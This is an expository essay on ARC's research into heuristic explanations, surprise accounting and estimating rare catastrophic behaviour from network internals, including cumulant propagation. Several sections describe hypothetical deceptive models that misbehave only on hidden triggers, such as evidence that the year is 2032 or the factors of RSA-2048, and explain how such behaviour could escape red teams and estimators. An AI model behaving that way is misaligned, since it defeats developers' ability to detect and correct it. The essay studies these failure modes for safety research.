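The second candidate is the set of networks that the same training procedure would have produced from other data. Yang and colleagues use a prequential code, in which a sender transmits the correct labels for a set of training examples in blocks. Sender and receiver both train the same network on the blocks sent so far and use it to encode and decode the next block, so the weights are never sent. They then subtract the code length that the finished network would have needed for the same labels from the total length of the prequential code. They proved that the expected difference is an upper bound on the description length of the trained weights for networks that fit their training data almost perfectly. The code for those weights assumes that the inputs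 and training procedure are fixed, while the labels and the randomness in training vary.

How surprising a fact is depends on which of these two classes it is compared with. If training always produces a certain pattern in the weights, whatever the labels, the pattern is very surprising compared with random weights and not surprising at all compared with other trained networks. Both comparisons are valid, but a total in bits means little unless the reader knows which one it uses. Yang and colleagues found that their code length tracks how much worse a network does on new images than on its training images, with correlations above 0.9 on two standard image collections. However, the code length doesn't identify the mechanism that the network learned.

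### Short descriptions that people can read

Interpretability researchers have also applied description length to explanations meant for people. Their usual tool is the sparse autoencoder, a network that rewrites another network's activations as a combination of a few "features" from a large dictionary. Researchers hope each feature corresponds to something a person can recognize. Training normally rewards sparsity, which means using few features at a time, because readability itself is hard to measure.

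Ayonrinde, Pearce and Sharkey (2024), in *Interpretability as Compression*, replaced sparsity with description length. They imagine sending the activations to a friend by transmitting the active features and a decoder that turns features back into activations. If L0 features are active out of a dictionary of D, and each active value takes B bits, the message takes at most about L0 × (B + log2 D) bits. For one layer of GPT-2, an early language model, a typical autoencoder has 65 active features out of 25,000. At 7 bits per value, the formula gives 1,405 bits per token (a word or piece of a word), compared with 5,376 for sending the layer's 768 activations directly.

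At the opposite extreme, the dictionary has a separate entry for every possible sequence of 128 tokens, and only one feature is active at a time. The paper gives 13,993 bits for this case, but its formula gives about 2,006. The published figure seems to come from multiplying B by log2 D instead of adding them. The typical autoencoder still has the shortest message, but the comparison favors it because it reproduces the activations only approximately, while the other two reproduce them exactly.

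The more persuasive evidence comes from images of handwritten digits. Ayonrinde and colleagues compared autoencoders that reproduced the images equally well. Those with many active features learned small fragments of digits, and the sparsest learned features close to whole digits from the dataset. The one with the shortest description learned strokes that several digits share, and a person might describe the digits the same way.

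Description length can also show when it is worth adding a separate feature for a combination of features. If features A and B each appear in 10 percent of cases, independently, adding a feature for "A and B together" makes the code sparser but increases the average message length from 0.938 to 0.954 bits. If A and B always appear together, the extra feature halves the average message length to 0.469 bits.

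These autoencoders compress the network's activations, which are closer to its mechanism than its outputs are. But they don't show how the weights produce those activations or what later layers do with them. The Alignment Research Center post suggests that a similar model of activations could hold the free parameters of a heuristic explanation, which an estimator would then use to deduce the network's behavior.

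Ayonrinde and colleagues don't assume that a short description will be readable, so they add a separate condition, "independent additivity", which requires the explanation of several features together to be roughly the sum of their individual explanations. Without it, a reader would have to track how every feature interacts with every other, and 25,000 features form more than 300 million pairs. Surprise accounting has no such condition, so the explanation with the lowest total could depend on interactions that nobody can follow.

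## If nobody reads the explanation, what tests it?

The Alignment Research Center (ARC) post that introduced surprise accounting described ARC's research as an attempt to combine interpretability with formal verification. A computer can check a proof that no person could follow, but a heuristic explanation isn't a proof, and a computer can process one correctly and still reach a false conclusion. ARC's researchers therefore mostly test the method that uses the explanations, by comparing its estimates with those from random sampling.

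### Proof checkers and estimators

A proof checker takes a statement and a supposed proof, then accepts or rejects the proof. A sound checker never accepts a proof of a false statement, so it doesn't matter who wrote the proof or why. A heuristic estimator takes a quantity and a set of arguments about it, then returns the best estimate given those arguments, without searching for others.

*Towards a Law of Iterated Expectations for Heuristic Estimators* (Christiano, Hilton and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of estimating the sum of the sixth decimal digits of the square roots of the whole numbers from 101 to 120. Before calculating any of them, one can treat each digit as equally likely to be anything from 0 to 9. The average is then 4.5, so the estimate for all 20 is 90. The digit for 101 turns out to be 5, which raises the estimate to 90.5. The digit for 102 is 4, which brings it back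 to 90. After all 20 calculations, the estimate is 78, the exact sum.

The first estimate was off by 12, even though it followed correctly from what was known. A computer can confirm that an estimate follows from the arguments, but not that it is close to the truth. Another argument can always change the estimate, whereas a valid proof stays valid whatever else is learned. Christiano and colleagues want estimators to respect proofs, so that if the arguments include a proof that a quantity lies between two limits, the estimate does too. But Wu (2025), in *Deduction-Projection Estimators for Understanding Neural Networks*, explains that heuristic arguments can't offer the soundness of a proof system, and that a suitable choice of arguments might lead the estimator to any wrong answer.

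### Keeping up with random sampling

For neural networks, ARC writes the estimator as G(θ, π, ε), where θ is the network's weights, π is the advice (the explanation in the form the estimator receives), and ε is the error tolerance. A smaller ε requires a more accurate estimate and allows more time. The network M turns a string x of n random ones and zeros into a number, and G estimates the average of that number over all possible strings. If the output is 1 for a failure and 0 otherwise, the average is the probability of failure. A generator can also turn the random digits into realistic inputs, such as pictures of animals.

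The matching sampling principle, which Eric Neyman and others at ARC proposed in 2025, is a conjecture about what such an estimator can achieve. For every network architecture there should be an estimator G, and for every setting of the weights there should be advice no longer than a fixed multiple of the weights, such that G meets three conditions for every ε:

1. Its running time is at most a fixed multiple of the time needed to run the network 1/ε² times.
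2. Its squared error is at most ε² × Var[M(x)], where Var[M(x)] is the variance of the network's output. This is the expected squared error from averaging 1/ε² random samples.
3. It is mechanistic.

With ε = 0.01, the budget is about 10,000 runs of the network. If the network fails on 30 percent of inputs, the variance is 0.3 × 0.7 = 0.21, so the squared error can be at most 0.000021, or an error of about half a percentage point.

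ARC is optimistic that a method based on structure can always do as well as sampling, even though sampling works on any network. Its reason is that a result which differs from the estimate by more than chance allows must have a cause, and advice can describe that cause. Suppose we estimate from a simple argument that a logic circuit with 100 inputs outputs TRUE half the time, but the true rate is 49 percent. About 10,000 random samples would reveal the difference, and with 2^100 possible inputs, a gap of this size can't be due to chance.

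One possible cause is that several gates share an input. If "A and B" and "B and C" were independent, both would be TRUE one time in 16, but because they share B, the rate is one in eight. Advice can include this fact. Another possible cause is that only ten of the 100 inputs affect the output, and the circuit happens to output TRUE for 49 percent of their 1,024 combinations. Then the advice only has to list those ten inputs, and G can try every combination. If G has time for only 512, it can count the rest as half TRUE and half FALSE, which gives about a quarter of the expected squared error of 512 random draws.

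That is a modest improvement, which is why the conjecture only requires G to match sampling. When a result depends on many unrelated coincidences, an estimator can do little except go through them. ARC's researchers expect an estimator that never does worse than sampling to do much better on trained networks, because training creates structure, but the conjecture doesn't imply this. They also argue that advice can be short, because an object with far more independent structure than it has room to store would be an "outrageous coincidence".

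### What "mechanistic" means

Random sampling meets the first two conditions, so the conjecture would be trivial without the word "mechanistic". But the word has no formal definition, as ARC's researchers acknowledged when they proposed the principle. ARC's 2026 overview of the agenda still offers only a working rule against ever assuming that unseen behavior resembles observed behavior.

ARC's main example shows how strict this rule is. Suppose the advice supports an estimate of 0 and contains nothing else of use. G runs the network on 100 of the 2^n possible inputs, and the output is 1 every time. Random sampling would give an estimated average of 1, but ARC's researchers want G to return 100/2^n. This counts the 100 known outputs as 1 and leaves the rest at 0, because nothing in the advice connects the known outputs to the others. The estimate is about 0.0001 for n = 20 and about 10^-28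 for n = 100. In a version Wu describes, the estimate starts at one half instead of 0 and barely moves if n is large.

If the network returns 1 for every input, 100/2^n is badly wrong, and a person who looked at the 100 results would do much better. ARC's researchers accept this because they believe such a network has a short explanation, and they want G to return 1 only when G has that explanation. They are concerned about networks that behave well on every input anyone is likely to test and badly on others. They apply the same rule to the parts of a network, so if two neurons are correlated on 100 samples, G may not assume they are correlated in general.

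Sometimes the strict rule gives a better answer than sampling. ARC's overview gives an example in which each whole number up to 2^30 scores +1 if it has an even number of prime factors (counting repeats) and −1 if it has an odd number. Averaging the scores of 1,000 random numbers typically gives an error of about 0.03. A mechanistic estimator can start by presuming that the two scores are equally common and unrelated from one number to the next. It adds up the same 1,000 scores but divides by 2^30, so its estimate is within a millionth of zero. The true average is also very close to zero.

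The 1,000 numbers in this example can be chosen at random, so a mechanistic method may use randomness. Avoiding randomness also isn't enough to make a method mechanistic. Wu points out that a method could replace random samples with the output of a deterministic program that imitates randomness, and it would still generalize from seen cases to unseen ones. One of Wu's own methods is a borderline case. It models the activations of each layer as a Gaussian distribution, and for every pair of neurons it needs a calculation that has no exact formula. Wu thinks sampling is acceptable there, because a problem with two variables is small enough to explore thoroughly. It is not obvious how large a problem can be before this justification no longer applies.

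The summary of Hilton's 2025 talk presents the matching sampling principle as a potential formal definition of mechanistic interpretability. The principle can't serve as one while it contains an undefined word. For now, researchers have to judge whether each new algorithm qualifies, though ARC's researchers say their opinions about this are strong enough for the principle to guide their work.

### Advice that states the answer

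The three conditions also have a loophole. The advice could be the correct average, say 0.49, and G could copy it. This would take almost no time and give no error, but it would explain nothing.

ARC's solution is to make G produce many estimates with the same advice. The network now takes a context c as well as the random input x, and G has to estimate the average output over x for a given c. In a language model, for example, c might be the topic of a conversation and x everything else that varies. The advice has to be written before c is drawn at random, and the limit on squared error applies to the average over contexts. If contexts are 100 bits long, there are 2^100 of them, so a table of answers would be far too long to serve as the advice, and useful advice has to help with contexts that its author hasn't seen.

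G only has to be accurate on average across contexts, because a context could be an arbitrary computer program that the network then runs, and no advice written beforehand could cover every program. But an average can hide a bad estimate. If G is wrong in one context out of a million, the average error hardly changes, yet that context might be the one where the network is dangerous.

### Trusting the advice

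The principle is only that good advice exists, and advice is useful only if someone can find it. ARC therefore has a second version, called "train and explain". A program runs alongside training, observes each step, and builds up the advice as training builds up the weights. It can use no more than a fixed multiple of the computation that training uses. If it uses the same amount, the total computation doubles, which ARC's researchers consider a small sacrifice to avoid a catastrophe.

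Neither version requires G to verify that the advice is true. The train-and-explain version limits the squared error averaged over both contexts and the random choices made in training. A method that meets this limit gives accurate estimates on average across training runs, even if nobody checks the advice.

ARC's researchers also argue that some true advice can't be verified without a lot of compute. Suppose a training program tries a million random settings of the weights and keeps the one with the highest average output. By luck alone, the winner will probably be nearly five standard deviations above the mean. A program that monitored the search can report this in one sentence, and G can raise its estimate to match. But someone who has only the finished weights can't confirm the report without running the network on a very large number of inputs.

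A version with verifiable advice would have to multiply G's time by the size of the weights, B bits, to allow for the possibility that somebody deliberately chose unlucky weights. There are 2^B possible settings of the weights, and the most extreme of that many random results is off by roughly √B times the usual amount, so its squared error is about B times as large as usual. For a network with billions of parameters, G would get billions of times as long as sampling needs, which ARC's researchers don't expect to be feasible.

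ARC does ask for verification in a related conjecture, the no-coincidence principle, which holds that any mathematical coincidence that is outrageous enough has a reason. Hilton explains that the formal version includes a verification algorithm but no particular proof system, because a reason can be a heuristic argument. So advice can be checked even if it isn't a proof, at least for the artificial circuits in that conjecture.

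For trained networks, ARC is relying on the program that monitors training. One argument for this is that somebody could in principle scramble the finished weights so that inspecting them would reveal nothing beyond the network's behavior. But accuracy on average over training runs is a much weaker guarantee than a proof. A developer about to release a network needs to know about that particular network, and has to trust that the explaining program worked as intended and that nobody tampered with its output.

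### Misleading selections of true facts

Even verified advice can be misleading. In the square root example, suppose someone supplies correct calculations for only the nine digits that are 5 or higher. Those digits add up to 60, and the other eleven still count as 4.5 each, so the estimate is 109.5. Calculations for only the eleven lower digits would give an estimate of 58.5. The true sum is 78, but a proof checker would accept every calculation in both selections.

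Christiano and colleagues call such arguments cherry-picked, and leave open whether G should detect them. They suggest that surprise accounting could help in the search for better arguments, though it wouldn't protect G from a bad one. The square roots are an example. Each digit had a one-in-ten chance of taking its value, so nine of them carry about 30 bits of surprise. Given only those nine high digits, a sum of 78 carries about 13 more. The total is 43 bits, compared with less than 6 for the sum without an explanation, so the accounting rejects the cherry-picked explanation. But calculating the 13 bits and the 6 requires knowing the true sum, and nobody knows the true probability of a failure too rare to observe.

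The 2024 paper's main purpose was to find a formal rule that any reasonable estimator would obey. Its starting point is that an estimator's errors should be unpredictable given the arguments it has already received. A similar law holds for people who reason by probability. Someone who expects to raise an estimate tomorrow should raise it today, so their best guess about their future estimate is their current one. Applied to G, the rule is

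G(G(Y | Π) | Π′) = G(Y | Π′)

where Y is the quantity, Π is a set of arguments, and Π′ is a subset of Π. For example, once G has the digit for 101, its estimate of the sum is 90.5. Its estimate of what it will return after also receiving the digit for 102 should be 90.5 too.

Christiano and colleagues found two problems with this rule, which they call iterated estimation. A programmer could satisfy it by adding a special case that recognizes expressions of this form and returns the required number, without making G any more reasonable. The rule also helps little in designing G, because it only constrains G's estimates of its own output.

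They then tried a more concrete rule. Over some known distribution of problems, G's errors should average zero and be uncorrelated with certain simple predictors of the answer. Linear regression, the standard way of combining predictors, satisfies this rule automatically, but it caused problems in both case studies. In the first, on products of correlated Gaussian variables, they proved that finding the exact regression can be as hard as counting the solutions of an arbitrary logic formula, for which no efficient method is known.

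The second case study was about the permanent of a square grid of numbers. To calculate it, you choose one number from each row and column, in every possible way, multiply the numbers in each choice, and add up the products. If none of the numbers is negative, the permanent can't be negative. But for a three-by-three grid with a single 1 and eight zeros, whose permanent is zero, the regression estimate is slightly below zero. A more natural way of combining the same predictors avoids negative answers but breaks the rule about errors. Someone also has to choose the distribution of problems, which is as arbitrary as choosing a reference class in surprise accounting.

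Christiano and colleagues rejected this second rule but had no satisfactory replacement. They kept two older requirements, respect for proofs and linearity (the estimate of a sum equals the sum of the estimates), but some unreasonable estimators meet both. The paper therefore clarified what a good general estimator would have to do, but provided neither such an estimator nor a formal test for one. According to the Alignment Research Center's *Research update*, most of this work dates from 2023, and by late 2024 the group was mainly trying to build statistical models of networks' activations.

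### From bits to squared error

Until 2025, by ARC's own account, its researchers had no particular benchmark for deciding when an estimate was good enough. They now mainly compare an estimate's squared error with that of random sampling for the same amount of computation. ARC's *AlgZoo* post of January 2026 still uses surprise accounting, but only as the test of full understanding.

Squared error is fairly easy to measure on a small network. A single estimate could be right by luck, so ARC's researchers test a method on many networks. Ideally, they would train the same architecture repeatedly from different random starting points. An option that takes less compute is to add enough random noise to one network's weights to change its accuracy noticeably, then average the squared error over many noisy copies.

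The results for the networks in *AlgZoo* are similar under the two standards, but not identical. The explanation of the ten-parameter network meets both. For the 32-parameter network, ARC's researchers made two estimates that use different amounts of computation. Both roughly match sampling, but the researchers are less sure that they fully understand the network. They say that matching sampling on the 432-parameter network would be a major breakthrough, and that fully understanding it would be even harder.

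Researchers have also used the new standard to get results on much larger networks. *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling* (2026) describes a method that uses no samples and is substantially more efficient than random sampling for wide networks with random weights. (An MLP, or multilayer perceptron, is a plain layered network.) The Alignment Research Center (ARC) has since launched a public contest to improve on its algorithms for such networks. But random weights contain no learned structure for advice to describe, so the advice is empty in ARC's formulation. Success on these networks is good evidence that the estimator works, but it doesn't test whether an unreadable explanation can be useful.

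Squared error is a practical working standard because anyone with enough computing power can measure it without choosing a reference class or counting bits of optimization. Progress by the stricter standard has been slow. In January 2026, about a year and a half after ARC named surprise accounting, the largest network that its researchers believed they more or less fully understood had 32 parameters.

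However, surprise accounting is better than squared error at judging an individual explanation. Squared error can only show that a method works on average, for quantities that somebody can measure in another way. With surprise accounting, stating the answer doesn't improve the score, because it adds as many bits to the explanation as it removes from the behavior, so random contexts aren't needed to prevent this. The accounting also penalizes a misleading selection of facts, as long as the true answer is known.

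ARC still plans to find mechanistic explanations of networks' behavior and use them to detect and address misalignment, as its returning executive director writes in *Returning to ARC*. But its researchers now use surprise accounting mainly to define a complete explanation, and they measure their progress in other ways. Their preferred measure can miss rare failures, since an estimate of zero has almost no squared error when the true probability is 10^-10.

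## How would an explanation give the probability of a rare event?

An explanation can give the probability of a rare event by splitting the event into parts that are common enough to measure. In an example from Eric Neyman of ARC, a catastrophe detector returns 1 only if a model's output meets three conditions at once, and each condition holds for one input in a million. If the structure of the model and its inputs shows that the conditions are independent, the probability of catastrophe is 10^-6 × 10^-6 × 10^-6, or 10^-18. Neyman says this method needs roughly 3 million samples, while direct sampling would need about 10^18.

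Three million samples, a million for each condition, would usually be too few. A million samples have about a 37 percent chance of containing no case of a one-in-a-million condition, and if any of the three conditions never appears, the estimate is zero. That would happen about three quarters of the time. With 100 million samples for each condition, the three rates would be accurate to about 10 percent and their product to about 17 percent. Direct sampling would still need a hundred billion times as many runs for the same accuracy.

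Hilton describes a similar structure inside the model that misbehaves once it detects the year 2032. Suppose one neuron checks the president's name, two others check other details, and the model misbehaves only if all three fire. An algorithm could find this combination in the weights even if nobody can write an input that makes all three fire. Mark Xu's 2024 post for the Alignment Research Center has a more extreme version, in which the detector flags an action that is "too large" in 20 directions at once. If the probability of being too large is one in 100 for each direction, multiplying the 20 probabilities gives an estimate of 10^-40.

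### If the conditions are related

These estimates depend heavily on the conditions being independent. If we know only that three conditions each have a probability of 10^-6, the probability of all three could be anything from zero, if two of them exclude each other, to 10^-6, if they always occur together. The upper limit is a trillion times Neyman's estimate. In Xu's example, if the 20 directions formed ten pairs that always rose together, the probability would be 10^-20 instead of 10^-40.

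Even a slight relation between the conditions can matter. Suppose one input in 100 million is of an unusual kind, for which each of Neyman's conditions holds half the time. These inputs make up only half a percent of the cases where each condition holds, so the separate rates look normal. But all three conditions hold for an eighth of the unusual inputs, which makes the probability of catastrophe at least 1.25 × 10^-9, more than a billion times the original estimate. Three million samples would have only a 3 percent chance of including one such input. An explanation that included the unusual inputs would correct the estimate, because one could then multiply the rates separately for each kind of input.

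Sometimes the relation isn't in the network. David Matolcsi left ARC in January 2025 because he had become very skeptical of its agenda. In *Obstacles in ARC's agenda*, Matolcsi (2025) imagines a model that behaves catastrophically when a prompt is extremely untrue, unnecessary and unkind. If each property appears twice in 10,000 samples, independence gives a probability of 8 × 10^-12. But untrue prompts may well be unkind more often than others because of the people who write them. ARC holds that an explanation needs to include such a correlation only if the model's weights represent it. Matolcsi finds this reasonable, but doubts that it would yield useful forecasts of ordinary misbehavior, since a model's weights probably don't represent how often users will trigger it.

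### Why a good score can hide a bad tail estimate

A low total surprise says very little about tail probabilities, because rare events contribute almost nothing to the total. A simple calculation, which is an illustration and not ARC's own, shows how little. Suppose a failure has a true probability p of 10^-9, but an explanation implies a probability q of 10^-12. The expected extra surprise per input is

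p log2(p/q) + (1 − p) log2((1 − p)/(1 − q))

which is about 8.5 × 10^-9 bits. Over a million inputs this adds up to less than 0.01 bits. Correcting the error would add at least one bit to the explanation, so the explanation with the wrong probability has the lower total. If the correction meant picking one feature out of a dictionary of 25,000, it would cost 14.6 bits and wouldn't pay for itself until about 1.7 billion inputs.

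An explanation that makes the failure a thousand times too rare usually scores slightly better than the correct one. The failure never happens in 999 out of 1,000 sets of a million inputs, and the wrong explanation assigns slightly less surprise to its absence. The error adds surprise only in the remaining set, where it adds about ten bits.

Xu noticed the same problem with KL divergence, the measure of expected extra surprise in the formula above. A feature that represents "lethality" might be very informative about whether an AI system will cause a catastrophe but almost useless for modeling its behavior on typical inputs. Xu listed finding a more suitable measure as a major open question.

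ARC's newer standard, the matching sampling principle, isn't enough either, since it only requires an estimator to be as accurate as random sampling with the same amount of computation. With N samples, the typical error for a small probability p is about 1/√(pN) times p. For p = 10^-9 and N = 10^6 (again an illustration, not ARC's figures), the error is about 30 times the true value. An estimator that always returned zero would pass, because its squared error would be a thousandth of what the standard allows. Reducing the typical error to half the true value would take 4 billion samples.

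In Neyman's example, multiplying three rates gives a far more accurate estimate than direct sampling. With 300 million runs, the typical error of direct sampling would be nearly 60,000 times the true probability, compared with 17 percent for the product. Estimates of rare-event probabilities in trained networks are useless without similar gains in accuracy, which the matching sampling principle doesn't guarantee.

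Wu and Hilton graded estimates of small probabilities with the Itakura–Saito loss, p/q − ln(p/q) − 1. It depends only on the ratio of the true probability p to the estimate q, so errors in tiny probabilities still count. An estimate of 10^-12 for a true probability of 10^-9 has a loss of about 992, and an estimate of zero has an infinite loss. Calculating the loss requires knowing p, so it can be used to grade a method on test cases but not to guide the search for an explanation of a failure whose probability nobody can measure.

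### Aiming the explanation at the tail

In 2024, a reader asked Hilton how to use surprise accounting in practice when we don't know that the claim that matters is true (for example, that a model never does some bad thing). Hilton suggested starting from a weaker claim that sampling already supports. If a million samples contain almost no failures, one can look for the best explanation of a failure rate below about one in a million, then work out what rate that explanation implies.

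This seems to work for Hilton's logic circuit. Suppose we know only that it outputs TRUE for at least 99 percent of the 256 combinations of inputs, so there can be up to two exceptions. Repeating the earlier calculation for this weaker claim gives totals of about 241 bits with no explanation, 95 with the final OR gate, 96 with the pattern of NOT gates as well, and 23 with the full explanation. The full explanation is still the best, and it implies that the circuit never outputs FALSE.

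The circuit is a favorable case, though, because one pattern rules out every failure. Suppose instead that a network fails when 60 internal signals are all on, that each is on half the time, and that 30 of them are duplicates of the other 30. If we presume that the signals are independent, we estimate a failure rate of 2^-60, or about 10^-18. The true rate is 2^-30, or about 10^-9. Both rates are consistent with seeing no failures in a million samples. Pointing out the duplicates would add 30 bits to the explanation, one for each duplicate, and would remove almost no surprise from the sampled result. The best explanation of that result would therefore leave the duplicates out and underestimate the failure rate by a factor of a billion.

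Hilton's other suggestion resembles fine-tuning, in which developers take a network trained for general purposes and train it further for a particular one. Researchers would first find the best explanation of the network's average loss, which should require a rich account of its general behavior. They would then refit that explanation with an objective that emphasizes the dangerous event, and count only the bits for what the refitting adds. If the general explanation already described the 60 signals, for instance, they would count only the 30 bits for the duplicates.

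The new objective is hard to choose because it can't reward getting close to the true tail probability, which nobody knows. Hilton said that ARC was considering objectives other than surprise accounting for this purpose.

### Modeling the activations

Xu's 2024 post proposed a more concrete method, modeling the probability distribution of a network's activations. The method treats the AI model and the catastrophe detector as one long network. It starts with the distribution of inputs, approximates the distribution of the first layer's activations, uses that to approximate the second layer's, and so on. The last layer's distribution gives the probability that the detector returns 1.

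The simplest version models each layer's activations as a multivariate Gaussian, with the mean and covariance that the previous layer's Gaussian would produce. This can give a positive probability to a catastrophe that no sample contains. But a Gaussian with the right mean and covariance can still have the wrong tails. If a failure requires an activation at least six standard deviations above its mean, a Gaussian gives it a probability of about 10^-9. A Laplace distribution with the same mean and standard deviation, which is also symmetric but has heavier tails, gives about 10^-4.

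A richer version represents each layer as a combination of features that vary independently, much as a sparse autoencoder does. An ordinary sparse autoencoder learns from sampled activations, which are unlikely to come from catastrophic inputs, so it may never learn the relevant features. ARC's version calculates a bound on its loss directly from the modeled distribution of the previous layer, so in principle it can respond to events too rare to sample. But the loss is still an average over inputs, so including a lethality feature would reduce it very little. By September 2024, none of ARC's experiments of this kind had beaten importance sampling.

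Xu considered the layer-by-layer approach fundamentally flawed because it discards information about how the network calculated each activation. Suppose the first layer calculates a complicated yes-or-no function of the input and passes on both the input and the answer. The second layer calculates the same function again and outputs 1 if the two answers agree. They always agree, so the true probability of outputting 1 is 1. But if the function is too scrambled for the activation model to capture, the model treats the two answers as independent coin flips and estimates the probability as 0.5.

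Modeling all the layers together would avoid this error, but a joint model may include combinations of activations that no input could produce. If the network checks that its own activations are consistent, the model will predict failures of a check that always passes. Including only combinations that some input could produce would prevent this, but it would also rule out reasonable guesses. Suppose there is an even chance that a function returns 1 for exactly one of its N inputs, and otherwise it always returns 0. If it is too hard to tell which case holds, a reasonable estimate of the probability that a random input gives 1 is 1/(2N). A model restricted to real inputs can't give a positive estimate unless an input that gives 1 exists, and nobody knows whether it does. Xu suggested estimating the probability from summary statistics such as means and covariances, without requiring that any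 complete distribution have those statistics.

### Deciding what to explain

Matolcsi also objects more broadly that nothing in ARC's plan yet directs explanatory effort toward mechanisms that are dangerous but rarely used. ARC's researchers call this the capacity allocation problem. The search for an explanation will tend to cover whatever improves its score most easily, and may run out of compute before it reaches a mechanism for deception.

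The search could also waste computation on explanations that go deeper than what the model learned. Suppose a model has learned that apples fall and that the Moon orbits the Earth, but not that gravity causes both. By most standards, an explanation that derived both facts from gravity would be better than one that listed them separately. But finding it would require rediscovering Newton's physics. Matolcsi points out that such searches could take far more computation than training did.

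A catastrophe detector might help narrow the search. One could work backward from the detector's output to the parts of the model that affect it, ignoring the rest. Matolcsi wrote in 2025 that ARC had no actual plan for doing this.

One reply to Matolcsi draws an analogy with training. Reducing the loss somehow settles which facts a model memorizes and which it derives from others, without anyone specifying this, and a suitable loss for explanations might do the same. The explanation would then derive deliberate deception from the model's goals and its other knowledge instead of accepting it as a basic fact. Matolcsi was not persuaded, because training only has to find what improves performance, whereas the explanation would have to cover scheming that does not affect performance, without also covering countless other things that do not affect it.

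Christiano, who announced his return as ARC's executive director in *Returning to ARC* in August 2026, now thinks ARC doesn't need to solve capacity allocation. On the current plan, a trillion-parameter network would have a single explanation of about a trillion parameters, built during training, that covers all its learned structure. The explanation would leave out details that have no pattern, and the estimator would handle them by using more computation on a question. A very specific question, one that takes n bits to pick out, might need about n more bits of advice.

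This is a clearer answer than ARC had before. An explanation with a trillion parameters can easily include 30 duplicated signals, and nobody has to decide in advance that they are important. But the search still has to find them. If it selects explanations by their average error on typical questions, the duplicates will matter as little as they did in the surprise total. The search would therefore have to record structure as training creates it, regardless of how often the network uses that structure. Christiano concedes that the new plan is much more ambitious and shifts the difficulty to its earlier steps.

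### Training against the estimate

ARC wants tail estimates mainly so that training can reduce them. Its 2026 overview describes using the advice to estimate the probability of catastrophe, then optimizing the model to lower that estimate. This generalizes adversarial training, in which developers train a model to handle bad inputs found by a red team. The red team would instead look for a distribution of inputs with a high estimated probability of catastrophe, and wouldn't need to find a specific catastrophic input.

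Hilton's 2032 example shows why this might be easier. Writing a newspaper article that would convince an intelligent model that the year is 2032 is hard, because one wrong detail could reveal that the article is fake. But a red team could randomize the president's name and other uncertain details, in the hope that a tiny fraction of the articles would be convincing. Sampling would probably miss those articles, so it would show no difference between a model that had improved and one that hadn't. Training could gradually lower an estimate based on three neurons, since halving the rate at which one of them fires would halve the estimate.

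The estimates might not need to be very accurate. Xu argues that catastrophic actions are so complex that a benign model would almost never take one by accident. A deceptive model would take them deliberately, and would sometimes mistake a test for a real opportunity. Its probability of catastrophe could therefore be tiny but still far higher than a benign model's. However, if harmless actions set off the detector more often than a deceptive model makes such mistakes, the two models will look the same.

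A deceptive model could also misbehave only after a signal that no red team would produce. Christiano's example is a model that behaves well until its input contains the prime factors of RSA-2048, a 617-digit number that nobody has factored. A red team that guessed a factor at random would have a chance of around 10^-308 of getting it right. Matolcsi expects such a small contribution to be impossible to distinguish from noise, so training would not remove the behavior. Hilton suggests that a red team could sometimes define a distribution by a property, such as "inputs that hash to a long string of zeros", without being able to produce any examples. That might work for the factors of RSA-2048, but only if somebody thought of them. Xu acknowledges this limitation and hopes that estimates can eventually use whatever information the AI system has about the inputs it will encounter.

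Training may also lower the estimate without making the model safer. In Neyman's example, suppose training reduces the rate of each condition from 10^-6 to 10^-7 but also causes the three to occur together. If the advice still treats them as independent, the estimate falls from 10^-18 to 10^-21, while the true probability rises to 10^-7, a hundred billion times its original value. ARC's overview calls for an estimator that is robust to such training. ARC's researchers hope to do this by updating the advice throughout training, so that it records a new correlation as soon as one forms.

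## How well have tail estimates from network internals worked?

Tail estimates from network internals have worked well for wide, shallow networks with random weights, but much less well for small language models. In both cases, researchers chose events common enough to measure with a very large random sample, so that they could check the estimates.

### Cumulant propagation

The best results come from *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling*, which ARC's researchers published in May 2026. The paper studies networks with n neurons in every layer and Gaussian inputs. Each weight is an independent draw from a Gaussian with mean 0 and variance 2/n, a common starting point for training. The algorithm takes one particular set of weights and estimates the network's average output over all inputs, without running the network on any of them.

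The method, cumulant propagation, models the activations layer by layer, like Xu's proposed method, and describes each layer's distribution by its cumulants. First-order cumulants are means, and second-order cumulants are variances and covariances. The third-order cumulant of three variables with mean 0 is the average of their product. If all three are the same variable, it measures how lopsided that variable's distribution is. A Gaussian distribution's cumulants above second order are all zero, so the higher orders measure how far a distribution departs from a Gaussian.

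The algorithm has four steps:

1. Start with the input, where every mean is 0, every variance is 1 and all other cumulants are 0.
2. Pass the cumulants through the first weight matrix.
3. Pass them through the activation function (usually a ReLU), using a polynomial approximation.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 for each later layer. The means at the end are the estimate of the average output.

Step 2 is exact. If a neuron's input is a weighted sum of activations X_i with weights w_i, the input's mean is the sum of w_i × mean(X_i), its variance is the sum of w_i w_j × cov(X_i, X_j) over all pairs, and its third cumulant is a similar sum over all triples.

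This step also explains why a few low orders are enough for a wide network, since each weight matrix brings the distribution back toward a Gaussian. Applying a ReLU to a standard Gaussian turns half the values into zeros, so the result is very lopsided, with a third cumulant of about 1.64 after rescaling to a variance of 1. If the next layer adds up 256 such activations, all independent and each with a weight of 1/16, the variance stays the same, because 256 × (1/16)² = 1. The third cumulant shrinks by a factor of 16, to about 0.10, because 256 × (1/16)³ = 1/16. The fourth shrinks by a factor of 256. Random weights have both signs, so the third-order contributions also partly cancel.

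Step 3 is harder because a ReLU has a kink at zero, and no finite list of cumulants determines its average output exactly. Polynomials are easier to handle. The average of a cubic, for instance, depends only on the first three cumulants. The algorithm therefore rewrites the activation function as a sum of Hermite polynomials, which begin 1, z, z² − 1, z³ − 3z. Under a standard Gaussian these are uncorrelated with each other, and cutting the sum off at any degree gives the best approximation of that degree in mean squared error. For a ReLU the first three terms are

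ReLU(z) ≈ 0.40 + 0.50z + 0.20(z² − 1)

At z = 2 this gives 2.0, which is correct. At z = 1 it gives 0.9 instead of 1, and at z = 0 it gives 0.2 instead of 0.

Suppose the inputs to two neurons have mean 0, variance 1 and covariance 0.1. The linear terms give their ReLU outputs a covariance of 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.025, and the quadratic terms add only 0.0008. But the linear term alone is a poor estimate of a neuron's variance, which is its covariance with itself. It gives 0.25, while the true value is 0.34. ARC's researchers therefore separately handle cumulants in which the same neuron appears more than once. For example, they calculate Gaussian variances exactly. If the highest order they track is odd, they also keep one summary number from the next order up. Without these steps, the error stopped shrinking as the networks got wider, and the method could no longer compete with sampling.

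Higher orders take much more computation. A layer of 256 neurons has 256 means, 32,896 distinct variances and covariances, about 2.8 million third-order cumulants and about 183 million fourth-order ones. ARC's researchers found a way to store the highest order in compressed form, which reduces the running time by a factor of about n.

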